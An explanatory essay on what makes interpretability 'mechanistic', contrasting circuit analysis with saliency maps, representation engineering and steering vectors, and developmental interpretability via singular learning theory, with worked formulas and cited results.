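# What makes interpretability "mechanistic": the contrast with saliency maps, representation engineering and developmental interpretability

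## How "mechanistic" was defined against saliency maps

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained neural networks by working out, from the numbers inside a network, which steps lead from its input to its output. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the name around 2020 to distinguish this work from saliency maps, the usual way of explaining image classifiers at the time. Researchers later defined two other programmes by contrast with mechanistic interpretability. Representation engineering starts from high-level concepts, such as honesty, and looks for the patterns inside a network that correspond to them. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms while a network trains. Researchers have also extended the label "mechanistic" to at least four senses, and they disagree about which work deserves it.

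A neural network computes in layers. Its *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, which set how strongly each unit in one layer excites or inhibits the units in the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for a particular input, such as an image or a sentence. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that shows up reliably in the activation of a single unit (a neuron) or in a weighted combination of several. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as detecting cars by combining detectors for wheels and windows.

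### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to the output. For a photograph, the result is a heatmap that is bright over the pixels with high scores. Saliency maps are one family of methods within explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. LIME and SHAP are two other XAI methods. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input and uses that model to estimate the importance of each part. SHAP divides the prediction among the parts of the input by approximating the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

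The basic saliency method is the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the network's score for some class, say "bird", and $x$ is the image, the map is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

It measures how far the score would move if someone changed each pixel by a tiny amount. This can mislead when the score has reached a plateau. The beak may have done much to push the score up, yet a slightly different beak would no longer change it, and the gradient there is close to zero. One remedy is to multiply the gradient by the input, entry by entry:

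$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

Another is integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $b$, typically all black, to the real one. For pixel $i$ the score is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i S\big(b + t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt,$$

where $\partial_i S$ is the gradient for that pixel and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image.

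Integrated gradients has a property called completeness: the scores of all the pixels sum to the difference between $S(x)$ and $S(b)$.

Other methods alter the calculation itself. Guided Backprop discards negative gradients wherever the backward pass goes through a ReLU, a unit that passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. This makes the pictures cleaner but removes any evidence against the class. GradCAM weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds the channels up, which gives a coarse heatmap. Guided GradCAM multiplies this heatmap by the Guided Backprop map to get the fine detail back.

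There is no ground truth for checking whether a saliency map is correct. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an image with $d$ pixels has $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps would fit. In practice, people often preferred the maps that looked best.

### The randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to detect maps that look good but don't reflect what the network has learned. If a map does reflect what the network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

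In their first test, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, with random numbers, working through 17 blocks from the top layer (nearest the output) to the bottom. After each block, they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In another version, they randomised a single layer at a time and left the rest unchanged.

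The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed as the weights were randomized. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed nearly the same however much of the network was randomized. Guided GradCAM's failure is unsurprising, since its map is a product that includes the Guided Backprop map.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave intermediate results. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after many blocks of the network had been randomised. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The maps still showed where the bird was, but no longer showed which pixels counted for or against the class.

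A linear function with two inputs, $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, is enough to reproduce the effect. Take the input $x = (1, 0)$ and two quite different sets of weights:

| | $w = (2, -1)$ | $w = (-0.5, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output $f(x)$ | 2 | −0.5 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (−0.5, 3) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |

The gradient is the weights, so all of it changes. Gradient times input marks only the first input in both cases, because the second input is zero. Only the size and sign of the remaining score differ, and a heatmap of absolute values hides the sign. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same numbers here. Adebayo and colleagues print an extra factor of one half in their formula for the linear case, which looks like a slip, since the scores would then sum to only half the output. The same thing happens with more inputs in an image of a white digit on a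 black background. Most pixels are zero, so the product traces the digit almost regardless of the weights.

The zero that gradient times input gives in the table is correct, because the second input was zero and contributed nothing. The method can therefore be right about contributions and still be of little use to someone who looks at the picture to see what the model has learned.

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks on them until they passed 95% accuracy on the training set. The networks could do this only by memorising the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Their gradient and GradCAM maps differed clearly from those of properly trained networks. Guided Backprop maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input,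 the signs of the scores changed but the digit stayed plainly visible, so an analyst judging by eye could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation. They compare this to medical scans, where an explanation that stays the same when someone assigns the diagnoses at random never explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

The failing maps largely show edges. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backprop's output was strikingly similar to that of a classical edge detector, which uses no model or training. They traced the similarity to architecture using a minimal network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over the whole image. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are switched on. That pattern is constant across a flat patch of sky but changes at the outline of an object, and the gradient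 changes with it. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random.

Passing the tests shows that a map depends on the weights or the labels, but not that the map is correct. Adebayo and colleagues offered their work as a step towards better evaluation, not as a verdict on existing methods. Researchers have since applied the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders, which are themselves a tool of mechanistic interpretability.

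### Replies to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task and the data. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well highlight it too. The similarity between the two maps may then be due to the simplicity of MNIST images and not be evidence against the saliency method. ImageNet photographs, with one object in the middle, may have the same problem.

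They therefore built tasks in which the right map was known in advance and a random network could not produce it by chance. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the cut ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to classify the modification and another to classify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. In a third, they joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. The maps now highlighted the object relevant to the task and differed from the maps of a random network. This held for both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop.

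That refutes the strong claim that Guided Backprop ignores the weights altogether. But for an ordinary photograph and an ordinary classifier, the Guided Backprop map still looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests, but argue that the weight test, done carefully, is too weak to rank one method above another. Their evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, and they examined only the weight test and two methods.

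In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on networks that both locate and name objects. They combined three detectors with four saliency methods (Guided Backprop and integrated gradients, each with and without averaging over noisy copies of the image) and scored by eye how much the maps changed when they randomised the weights. EfficientDet-D0, the most modern detector, scored 7 with all four methods. Faster R-CNN, an older one, scored 5 with integrated gradients and only 1 with Guided Backprop. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends more on the network than on the saliency method.

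They acknowledge that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so Guided Backprop has no negative gradients to discard and reduces to the plain gradient, which had already passed in 2018. The scores also rest on only 15 sampled detections. Still, both replies suggest that whether a method passes depends on the network and task, so the 2018 results do not automatically carry over to a new setting.

### Reverse engineering

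By 2020, saliency maps, the best-known interpretability method, were under suspicion, and Olah chose the word "mechanistic" in that setting. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, describes a time when "machine learning" mostly meant image classification and "interpretability" mostly meant saliency. It reports that Olah has confirmed more than once that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods. It dates the term's first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal *Distill* between March 2020 and April 2021.

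*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first essay in the series, examined an image classifier called InceptionV1. Its contributions note credits Olah with early attempts to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". The car detector is a good example. A saliency map for a photograph of a car would highlight some of the car's pixels. Olah and colleagues instead followed the weights leading into one neuron and found that it responds when window detectors fire in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors fire in the lower part. This finding describes a procedure, and it also holds for images nobody has looked at yet.

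It is also falsifiable. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They also set all the weights by hand for a family of curve-detecting neurons, following their account of how curve detection works, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

The approach had a weakness from the start, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues called this a major challenge for their programme.

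Several members of the OpenAI group moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. There, in 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, as the attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers" (the architecture behind modern language models), much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Olah's 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, explained the analogy in more detail. The weights correspond to the compiled program, the activations to the state of the program while it runs, and the features to its variables. A network has no source code, because training produces the weights directly from an objective, so the researcher has to supply a substitute.

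### Induction heads

Suppose a language model reads "ABABA" and correctly predicts "B", and we want to know how it did so. A saliency map would score the five letters, and might give the highest score to the second "B". That result fits a model that copies the letter two places before the letter being predicted, but it fits equally well a model that finds the last earlier "A" and copies the letter after it. The two rules give different answers on "ABCA", where the first gives "C" and the second "B".

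In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described the components that do this job, which they called induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from one position in the text to another, and here two of them work in sequence:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies to each position a record of the letter before it. Both "B"s now carry the information "preceded by A".
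2. A head in a later layer, working at the final "A", matches that "A" against these records and finds the two "B"s.
3. The later head copies the letter it finds there, and the score for "B" as the next letter rises.

The induction-head explanation fits the 2021 definition because it identifies the components, the information each one passes on, and the order in which they act. But it is still partial. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention a stricter standard that requires researchers to trace the complete path from input to output, and by that standard induction heads are only one piece of the explanation.

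### Activation patching

An explanation of a model in terms of its components can be plausible but false, just as a heatmap can. Researchers usually check such explanations with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first uses on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues and the other by Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

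To test a suspected induction head, a researcher could run the model on "ABABA" and store all its activations, then run it on "ACACA", where the right answer is "C". The researcher would then run "ACACA" again, but replace the head's output at the final position with its stored output from "ABABA". If the head delivers the answer, the prediction should shift from "C" towards "B".

To measure the swing, let $m$ be the score for "B" minus the score for "C". Suppose, with invented figures, that $m$ is 4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second. If patching the head raises $m$ from −4 to 2, it restores 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, or 75%. Patching a head that plays no part in the task would leave $m$ at −4.

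Patching results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. The same pair can't be used to test the earlier head, because the second and fourth letters of "ACACA" are also marked as "preceded by A", so patching would replace that record with an identical one. Testing the earlier head requires a prompt such as "DBDBA", where no letter follows an "A". Putting the "preceded by A" records from "ABABA" into that run should make the later head find the "B"s and copy them. A null result from one pair of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a component is idle. A positive result identifies one causal path, but others may operate in parallel.

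### The return of gradients

Patching is slow. Each component needs a run of its own, and a large model has a great many components. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effect of every patch at once with a gradient:

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupt}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Here $a_{\text{clean}}$ is a component's activation on the first prompt, $a_{\text{corrupt}}$ is its activation on the second, and the gradient is computed on the second prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every component in the network.

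The formula resembles gradient times input, with an activation in place of the pixel and the other prompt in place of the black baseline image. Like any method that relies on the slope at a single point, it can miss effects that appear only farther from that point. Suppose a component affects the output only once its activation exceeds 1, so that $m = \max(0, a - 1)$, and the activation is 0 in the corrupt run and 3 in the clean one. Real patching raises $m$ by 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. It therefore works best for drawing up a shortlist that researchers can then check with real patches.

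Saphra and Wiegreffe take the return of gradients as a sign that the field has given up its original aim of distinguishing itself from saliency, which seems too strong. Olah and colleagues were already using gradients in 2020, when they pictured what a neuron responds to by adjusting an image step by step until the neuron fired strongly. They objected to explanations that stop at the input. Attribution patching uses gradients to score parts inside the network, and its scores estimate the result of an experiment that can be run directly.

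By 2025 attribution had become part of how researchers find circuits in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, describes a line of research in which a model's computation is broken into features and attributions are traced from one feature to the next, up to the final prediction. It cites work by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues (2025) as part of this research.

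Saliency maps over pixels and words still have a more modest role. Barez and colleagues describe them as scalable and widely used, and recommend them for triage, debugging and a first audit. They also repeat long-standing concerns that different methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's weights. They consider saliency maps insufficient on their own for explaining how a network computes its answer. They require mechanistic work to engage with the model's internals and to back causal claims with interventions. A heatmap over a photograph meets neither criterion, while attribution patching meets the first and, once someone has run the patches, the second.

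## Representation engineering and its top-down approach

Representation engineering meets both of those criteria, since its practitioners look inside the network and test what they find by changing it. But *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the approach, presented it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability that takes representations, rather than circuits, as its unit of analysis. A representation is a pattern of activations across many units, which practitioners treat as a vector. They look for the vector that corresponds to a concept without examining the circuits that produce it.

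### The case for starting from representations

Zou and colleagues took the contrast from neuroscience. On the Sherringtonian view, cognition results from connections between neurons, and explaining it means tracing circuits. On the Hopfieldian view, cognition takes place in representational spaces, which populations of neurons implement through their joint activity. Zou and colleagues credit the Sherringtonian view with explaining simple mechanisms but consider the Hopfieldian view more promising for higher cognition. They associate mechanistic interpretability with the Sherringtonian view.

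Zou and colleagues also use the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the parts that implement the algorithm. A circuits researcher describes the algorithm as node-to-node connections, implemented by neurons and pathways. Zou and colleagues describe it as movement through a representational space, implemented by the activity of large populations of neurons. Both approaches therefore cover the same two levels, and "top-down" refers to the size of the units rather than to a higher level in Marr's scheme.

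Another argument is that complex systems have emergent properties that their parts lack, so the parts may be the wrong thing to study. In an appendix, Zou and colleagues write that representation engineering is "not applied mechanistic interpretability, just as biology is not applied chemistry". In the same passage, they say that the two can overlap, and they call for research on both. They also accept that representations can be derived from interactions among neurons, and object only that deriving them this way may not be useful.

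The body of the paper goes further and argues that circuits are unlikely to explain networks fully "even in principle". Its evidence is that image networks called ResNets still work surprisingly well after researchers remove entire layers, and that language models behave similarly. If each layer performed an indispensable step, removing one should break the computation.

That evidence rules out only a very simple kind of circuit. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total. For an input $x$ and two layers $f$ and $g$, the result is $x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$. Deleting $f$ leaves $x + g(x)$, which is a different computation but may still work well enough. A circuit can include parallel paths like these, as well as backup components that take over when another fails. Barez and colleagues note that transformers often process the same information in many places, so a component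 with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. Redundancy makes circuits bigger and harder to find, but it doesn't show that they are absent.

### Linear artificial tomography

The main method in *Representation Engineering* for finding a concept's vector is linear artificial tomography (LAT), which Zou and colleagues modelled on brain imaging. It has five steps:

1. **Write contrasting prompts.** For a concept such as truthfulness, the researcher puts various statements into a template asking how much truthfulness each contains. For a behaviour such as honesty, the same statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one.
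2. **Collect activations.** The researcher runs the model on each prompt and stores the activations at a chosen layer. For concepts these usually come from the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt, and for behaviours from every token of the response.
3. **Take differences.** The researcher pairs the activations, subtracts one from the other and scales each difference to length one. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough.
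4. **Find the main direction.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to the differences, it gives the *reading vector*, $v$.
5. **Score new inputs.** The score is the dot product $R^\top v$, where $R$ is the activation for the new input. A higher score means more of the concept.

Subtraction removes what the two prompts share, such as topic and wording. PCA then subtracts the average difference, which would discard much of the direction the researcher wants if every difference ran from dishonest to honest. For behaviours, Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every second difference. This brings the average close to zero, so honesty remains as variation among the differences, which PCA can detect.

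"Representation Engineering" calls its method unsupervised because PCA needs no labels. But PCA can't distinguish a direction $v$ from its opposite, $-v$, so the paper uses a small set of labelled examples to choose the sign, and also to choose the best layer. It also reports that an unlucky sample of prompts can lead PCA to a superficial feature, which makes a small fraction of runs much less accurate.

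LAT is closely related to the linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations to predict some property of the input. Like LAT, a probe gives a direction and scores an activation by its dot product with that direction, but training picks the direction that best separates the labels. Language researchers were using probes by 2016, and they soon ran into a problem much like the one with saliency maps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many poorly controlled probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

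This history underlies an objection from Yonatan Belinkov, who had published a survey of probes in 2022. In a comment reproduced by Saphra and Wiegreffe, he welcomes *Representation Engineering* as important work but says that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. The paper does cite his survey, as well as a 2021 study in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed probe directions from a model and measured what it could no longer do, but it covers this literature in only a few lines. Belinkov's objection weakens the paper's claim to a new approach more than it weakens the experimental results.

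### From reading to control

Once researchers have a vector, they can use it to change the model's behaviour, which they call steering. The simplest operation is to add it to the activation, or subtract it. Another is to project it out, which removes whatever part of the activation lies along $v$:

$$R' = R - \frac{R^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v.$$

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one, and $R = (2, 1)$. The score is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$.

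| Operation | New activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Add $v$ | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 |
| Project out $v$ | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Zou and colleagues also use a conditional version, which adds $v$ if the score is positive and subtracts it if the score is negative. This increases the magnitude of the score without changing its sign.

A reading vector shifts the model's activations in the same direction for every input. *Representation Engineering* introduced the *contrast vector*, which depends on the input. The model processes the input with two opposite instructions, such as to answer truthfully and to answer untruthfully, and the contrast vector is the difference between the resulting activations. Because changing one layer affects later ones, the method works through the layers in order and recomputes the contrast at each layer it modifies. This takes more than three times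 the usual computation.

Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) moves that extra computation into training. It trains small matrices attached to the model's attention weights until the activations come close to the original activations plus the contrast vector. The matrices can then be merged into the model, which runs at its normal speed.

### The TruthfulQA results

The best-known results in the 2023 paper come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In the version Zou and colleagues used, the model has to pick the one true answer from several. Standard scoring takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. As a stronger baseline, they prompted the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-step verbal scale. They compared both with LAT, using three different sets of prompts to find the reading vector, on a family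 of models that is now long out of date:

| LLaMA-2-Chat model | Standard scoring | Prompted heuristic | Reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Reading the largest model's activations more than doubled the standard score, but asking the model directly achieved most of that gain. For the 13B model, reading activations with one of the three prompt sets scored slightly lower than asking. Zou and colleagues attribute much of the gap between standard scoring and LAT to dishonesty, meaning that the model gives answers at odds with its internal concept of truth. The gap could also arise because standard scoring measures how probable an answer is as text, and popular misconceptions are common in text.

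These figures measure how well someone can extract the right answer from the activations, not how well the model itself answers. The gain of 18.1 percentage points that Zou and colleagues report in their introduction comes from a separate experiment on controlling the model, in which contrast vectors raised the 13B model's standard score from 35.9% to 54.0%. LoRRA raised it to 47.5%, and adding a fixed reading vector raised it to 42.4%. Zou and colleagues report that instructing the model to be truthful did not raise the score.

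### Four grades of evidence

The difference between reading and control is part of a wider scheme in which Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment:

- **Correlation:** the direction predicts the concept, including on new kinds of data.
- **Manipulation:** strengthening or suppressing the direction changes behaviour, which is evidence of a causal effect.
- **Termination:** removing the direction damages performance, which suggests that it is necessary.
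- **Recovery:** after complete removal of the concept, putting the direction back restores performance, which suggests that it is sufficient.

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" describes its own evidence as mostly correlation and manipulation. It does include a termination test, which removes a direction to see whether accuracy drops, for "utility", meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is. The paper compares several ways of extracting a utility direction from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, gave the most accurate classifier, but adding its direction had little or no effect on what the model wrote. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" did well on correlation and manipulation, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The difference between the average activations for pleasant and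 unpleasant scenarios performed best across the three tests.

A probe can be good at reading a concept but bad at steering, for a reason Stefan Haufe and colleagues described for brain imaging in 2014. Suppose one unit carries the concept plus some noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But the concept changes only the first unit, so the direction for steering is $(1, 0)$, which a difference of averages would find. Adding the probe's direction also pushes the second unit down, which a real change in the concept would not do.

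The manipulation test for utility also has a weakness, because a direction that merely made the prose more cheerful would pass it. Zou and colleagues had the model complete 250 unfinished scenarios and used a sentiment classifier to judge whether steering had made the endings more pleasant.

### How well steering works

Later work has tested steering on a wider range of behaviours. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. They computed each steering vector as an average difference between activations and added it to Llama-2-7B-Chat. On average, the model's preference shifted towards the intended answer, but it moved the wrong way in about a third of individual cases, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

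Steering worked best where the differences for individual examples pointed in roughly the same direction. Where they scattered, there was no single direction for the average to capture. This is a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, which most representation engineering assumes. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find much more support for the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, than for the strong form, that all are.

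Braun and colleagues also derived vectors for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt. The vectors steered about equally well but often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). So a vector that steers honesty successfully is not necessarily the model's own representation of honesty.

These experiments covered one model and multiple-choice questions, but the pattern isn't confined to that model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, describes earlier tests by Daniel Tan and colleagues on two models, in which the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures into four types. The most common type accounts for 30–90% of failures, depending on the model family, and occurs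 when the activation for the prompt already points against the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. It could also mean that the model encodes the opposite and the steering was too weak to overcome it.

*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared steering with other methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma-2 models. The two tasks were to detect a concept in a text and to make the model work the concept into its answers. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a very low score on any one makes the overall score low. The comparison included sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels.

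| Method | Detection (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best method for steering. As in the utility experiment, the linear probe was excellent at detection but nearly useless for steering. LAT did poorly on both, though Wu and colleagues paired its activations at random. Zou and colleagues had found that random pairs often suffice but that closely matched ones can work better, so LAT might have scored higher with matched pairs.

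*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) has since partly rebutted the result for sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the autoencoders' features had poor labels, and relabelled them by checking which were active on Stack Exchange posts with particular tags, such as "baseball". With the new labels, steering came close to the score *AxBench* had reported for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning (0.615 on average), but still fell short of prompting. Their procedure keeps only the 50 best matches between features and labels, so it tests concepts for which the autoencoder has a good feature, whereas *AxBench* sampled its concepts from an existing list. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of "controlled damage" to the model, of little use in products but valuable in research as a causal test of what a feature means.

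### What a direction leaves unexplained

If adding a vector reliably makes a model more honest, activations along that vector can influence its answers. This doesn't show which components produce the vector, which ones respond to it, or whether the model relies on it when nobody intervenes. Barez and colleagues add that steering may alter several features at once, or work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They count steering as evidence of causal influence, which does not by itself explain the mechanism.

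Mechanistic researchers study single directions too. Curt Tigges, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models represent sentiment along a linear direction, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count this among the work of the mechanistic community. Barez and colleagues include representation engineering in their survey of mechanistic interpretability. Finding a direction and changing activations along it therefore can't distinguish representation engineering from mechanistic work. The clearer difference is whether researchers also trace how the network produces and uses the direction.

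Some researchers have begun to trace how steering works inside a model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) follows the effects of a "bread" vector injected at layer 37 of a language model. One path starts with a feature related to food and meals, which the vector probably activates. It then runs through several more general features to one at layer 60 that is active just before affirmative answers. A steering score alone could not reveal these intermediate steps between the concept and the decision.

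In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) looked for complete circuits. They studied vectors that control whether a chat model refuses a request, using three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They adapted activation patching by treating the steered run as the clean one and the unsteered run as the corrupt one. They estimated the importance of every connection with a version of integrated gradients that averages over ten steering strengths. They then steered the model while holding all connections outside the candidate circuit at their unsteered values.

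Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect, while the remaining connections recovered almost none of it. In two of the models, vectors produced by three different methods had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. These shared circuits help explain how vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects.

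The circuits also show how the steering effect spreads. An attention head selects which positions to read from and determines what to copy from them. When Cheng and colleagues froze every head's selection at its unsteered values, steering performance fell by only 8.83%, so the vectors act on attention mainly by changing what the heads copy.

This is a circuit-level account of an effect that representation engineers found from the top down, so it counts against a strict division between the two approaches. But it covers only one behaviour, and only the layers from the point of intervention onwards. It does not explain how an unsteered model arrives at such a direction in its earlier layers.

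## Developmental interpretability and the study of training

Circuit researchers and representation engineers usually start with a finished network. Developmental interpretability instead studies training, to find out when and why each part of a network's structure formed. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden, July 2023) set out the programme. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism by following its growth from the embryo. Later that year Hoogland and several collaborators launched Timaeus, a research organisation, to pursue the agenda.

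The basic idea was older, and the agenda credits Naomi Saphra with it. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine *The Gradient*, Saphra criticised methods that analyse only a model's final state. A structure that looks important at the end of training may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that the model never used.

Saphra gives an example from work in which she and her co-authors trained text classifiers from different random starts. The classifiers fell into clusters that generalised differently, but one cluster might have contained runs that were just slower to reach the other. The team checked this using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it over time, though some others moved to the better cluster. Saphra recommends running any analysis on several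 checkpoints, but adds that causal claims still require interventions. She repeated the case for studying a model's origins to Quanta Magazine (2025).

The 2023 agenda added a mathematical framework, singular learning theory (SLT), which the statistician Sumio Watanabe founded. Its organising idea was the phase transition, a sudden change from one kind of solution to another. Induction heads were a main example because they form within a short window of training. Hoogland and colleagues hoped to explain a finished network one transition at a time, but they also listed ways this could fail. Transitions might account for only a small part of the structure, or happen so constantly that nobody could sort them. Each one might involve most of the network, or the structures they produce might not add up to an account of the whole.

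Some researchers use the term "developmental interpretability" more loosely. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) includes probing, causal tracing and circuit analysis applied to the training process.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory (SLT) starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour. For example, if the output depends only on the sum of two weights, $u + v$, then raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the loss, the error that training reduces, constrains the weights near their trained values.

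Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor that appears in some cases,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC.

Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its loss is $u^2 + v^2$. The weight settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and area $\pi\epsilon$, so the LLC is 1. If the loss is instead $(u+v)^2$, they form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and whose length depends only on the size of the neighbourhood. The LLC is then 1/2, even though the model still has two weights. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the area of the disc but leaves 71% of the strip's area.

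In general, a direction adds 1/2 to the LLC if the loss rises quadratically along it, 1/4 if the loss rises only as $u^4$, and nothing if the loss stays flat. A solution with a lower LLC is therefore simpler, in the sense that its weights need less precision.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for millions of weights, so researchers sample. They start from the trained weights $w^*$ and run gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards $w^*$. They then compare the average loss of the samples with the loss at the start:

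$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of data samples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling is weighted towards low loss. If we ignore the pull, the samples for the one-weight loss $u^2$ follow a bell curve with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. The average loss is also $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2, which is the correct value.

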